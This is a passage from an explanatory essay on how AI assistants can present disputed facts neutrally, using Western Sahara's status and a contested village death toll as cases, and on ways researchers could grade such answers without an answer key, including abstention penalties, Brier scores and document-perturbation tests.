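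| What is its status at the United Nations? | The UN lists it as a non-self-governing territory, which means that it considers decolonisation incomplete. In October 2025 the Security Council backed talks based on Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty, and called for a settlement that provides for self-determination. |

A model can state the first two rows flatly because both sides broadly accept them as descriptions. The answer on recognition names some governments and gives dates. It avoids an exact count of countries that recognise the Sahrawi republic, because the total depends on how one treats governments that have suspended recognition. The last row separates the Security Council's support for a plan from the territory's formal status, which the resolution did not change.

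Word choice also matters. The OpenStreetMap Wiki describes Western Sahara as partly under the control of the "self-proclaimed" Sahrawi republic and partly "occupied" by Morocco. Supporters of the republic would object to "self-proclaimed", and Morocco would object to "occupied". A volunteer's work list on OpenStreetMap more plainly describes one part as administered by Morocco and the other as self-administered but claimed by Morocco. "Controls" is similarly neutral, but it leaves out a legal argument. The UN General Assembly referred to Moroccan occupation in 1979, and an assistant should mention this if the user asks whether Morocco's presence is lawful.

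The date in the heading matters because parts of the answer can change quickly. The Security Council's 2025 resolution extended the UN mission in Western Sahara only until October 31, 2026. An assistant that gets this question now should look up what the Council did next and check whether any more governments have changed their position.

### Grading without an answer key

Researchers who used Wikipedia as the answer key would mark down the better answer about the village because it doesn't simply state 12. They could instead grade each sentence against the source it describes. They could check the agency's report to see whether the army said 12, and the newspaper to see whether three residents said about 40. For Western Sahara, they could use the UN's list of territories and governments' own statements. They would not have to decide who was right about the deaths or who should own the territory.

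This catches false statements but misses omissions. "The army said that 12 people died" would get full marks even if the assistant had found the residents' account and left it out. Graders also need a checklist of what a good answer should include. They could ask one person from each side of a dispute to write it before seeing any answers, and keep the items that both accept. An army supporter and a resident who may never agree on the death toll can still agree that the army said 12 and the residents said 40.

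Graders also need a rule for abstention. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty for errors, a model should always guess. With *k* = 1, it should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with *k* = 3, when it is more than 75% likely. A higher penalty makes sense for questions such as who carried out an attack, where a wrong answer could put people in danger.

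To test a model's confidence, researchers could use past attacks where a later investigation established the facts. They would give the model only documents from the first week after each attack and ask how likely the official figure was to be right. One standard measure, the *Brier score*, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the figure was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. If the official figure was wrong, a model that had given it an 80% chance would score 0.8² = 0.64, and one that had given it 20% would score 0.04. The attacks would have to be recent or disguised, or the model might draw on the investigation's findings from its training data. The sample would also over-represent places where attacks are investigated.

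For a village that nobody has investigated, researchers could change the documents and see whether the answer changes as it should:

| Change to the documents | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| Add ten more reprints of the agency's story | Keeps the same confidence in 12 |
| Add a fourth resident who separately saw the bodies | Becomes less confident in 12 |
| Remove the regional newspaper's report | Attributes 12 to the army and mentions that no other account turned up |
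| Add a forensic report identifying 38 bodies | Gives 38 as the number identified and explains that the army's figure was too low |
| Translate the question into the residents' language | Gives the same facts |

Researchers can run these tests without knowing how many people really died. The first test would probably be the hardest for models like those Schuster and colleagues studied, which changed their answers when given the same table twice. Researchers should also reword the reprints, because outlets often edit agency copy. A model that ignores only exact duplicates would still count many reprints as separate reports.
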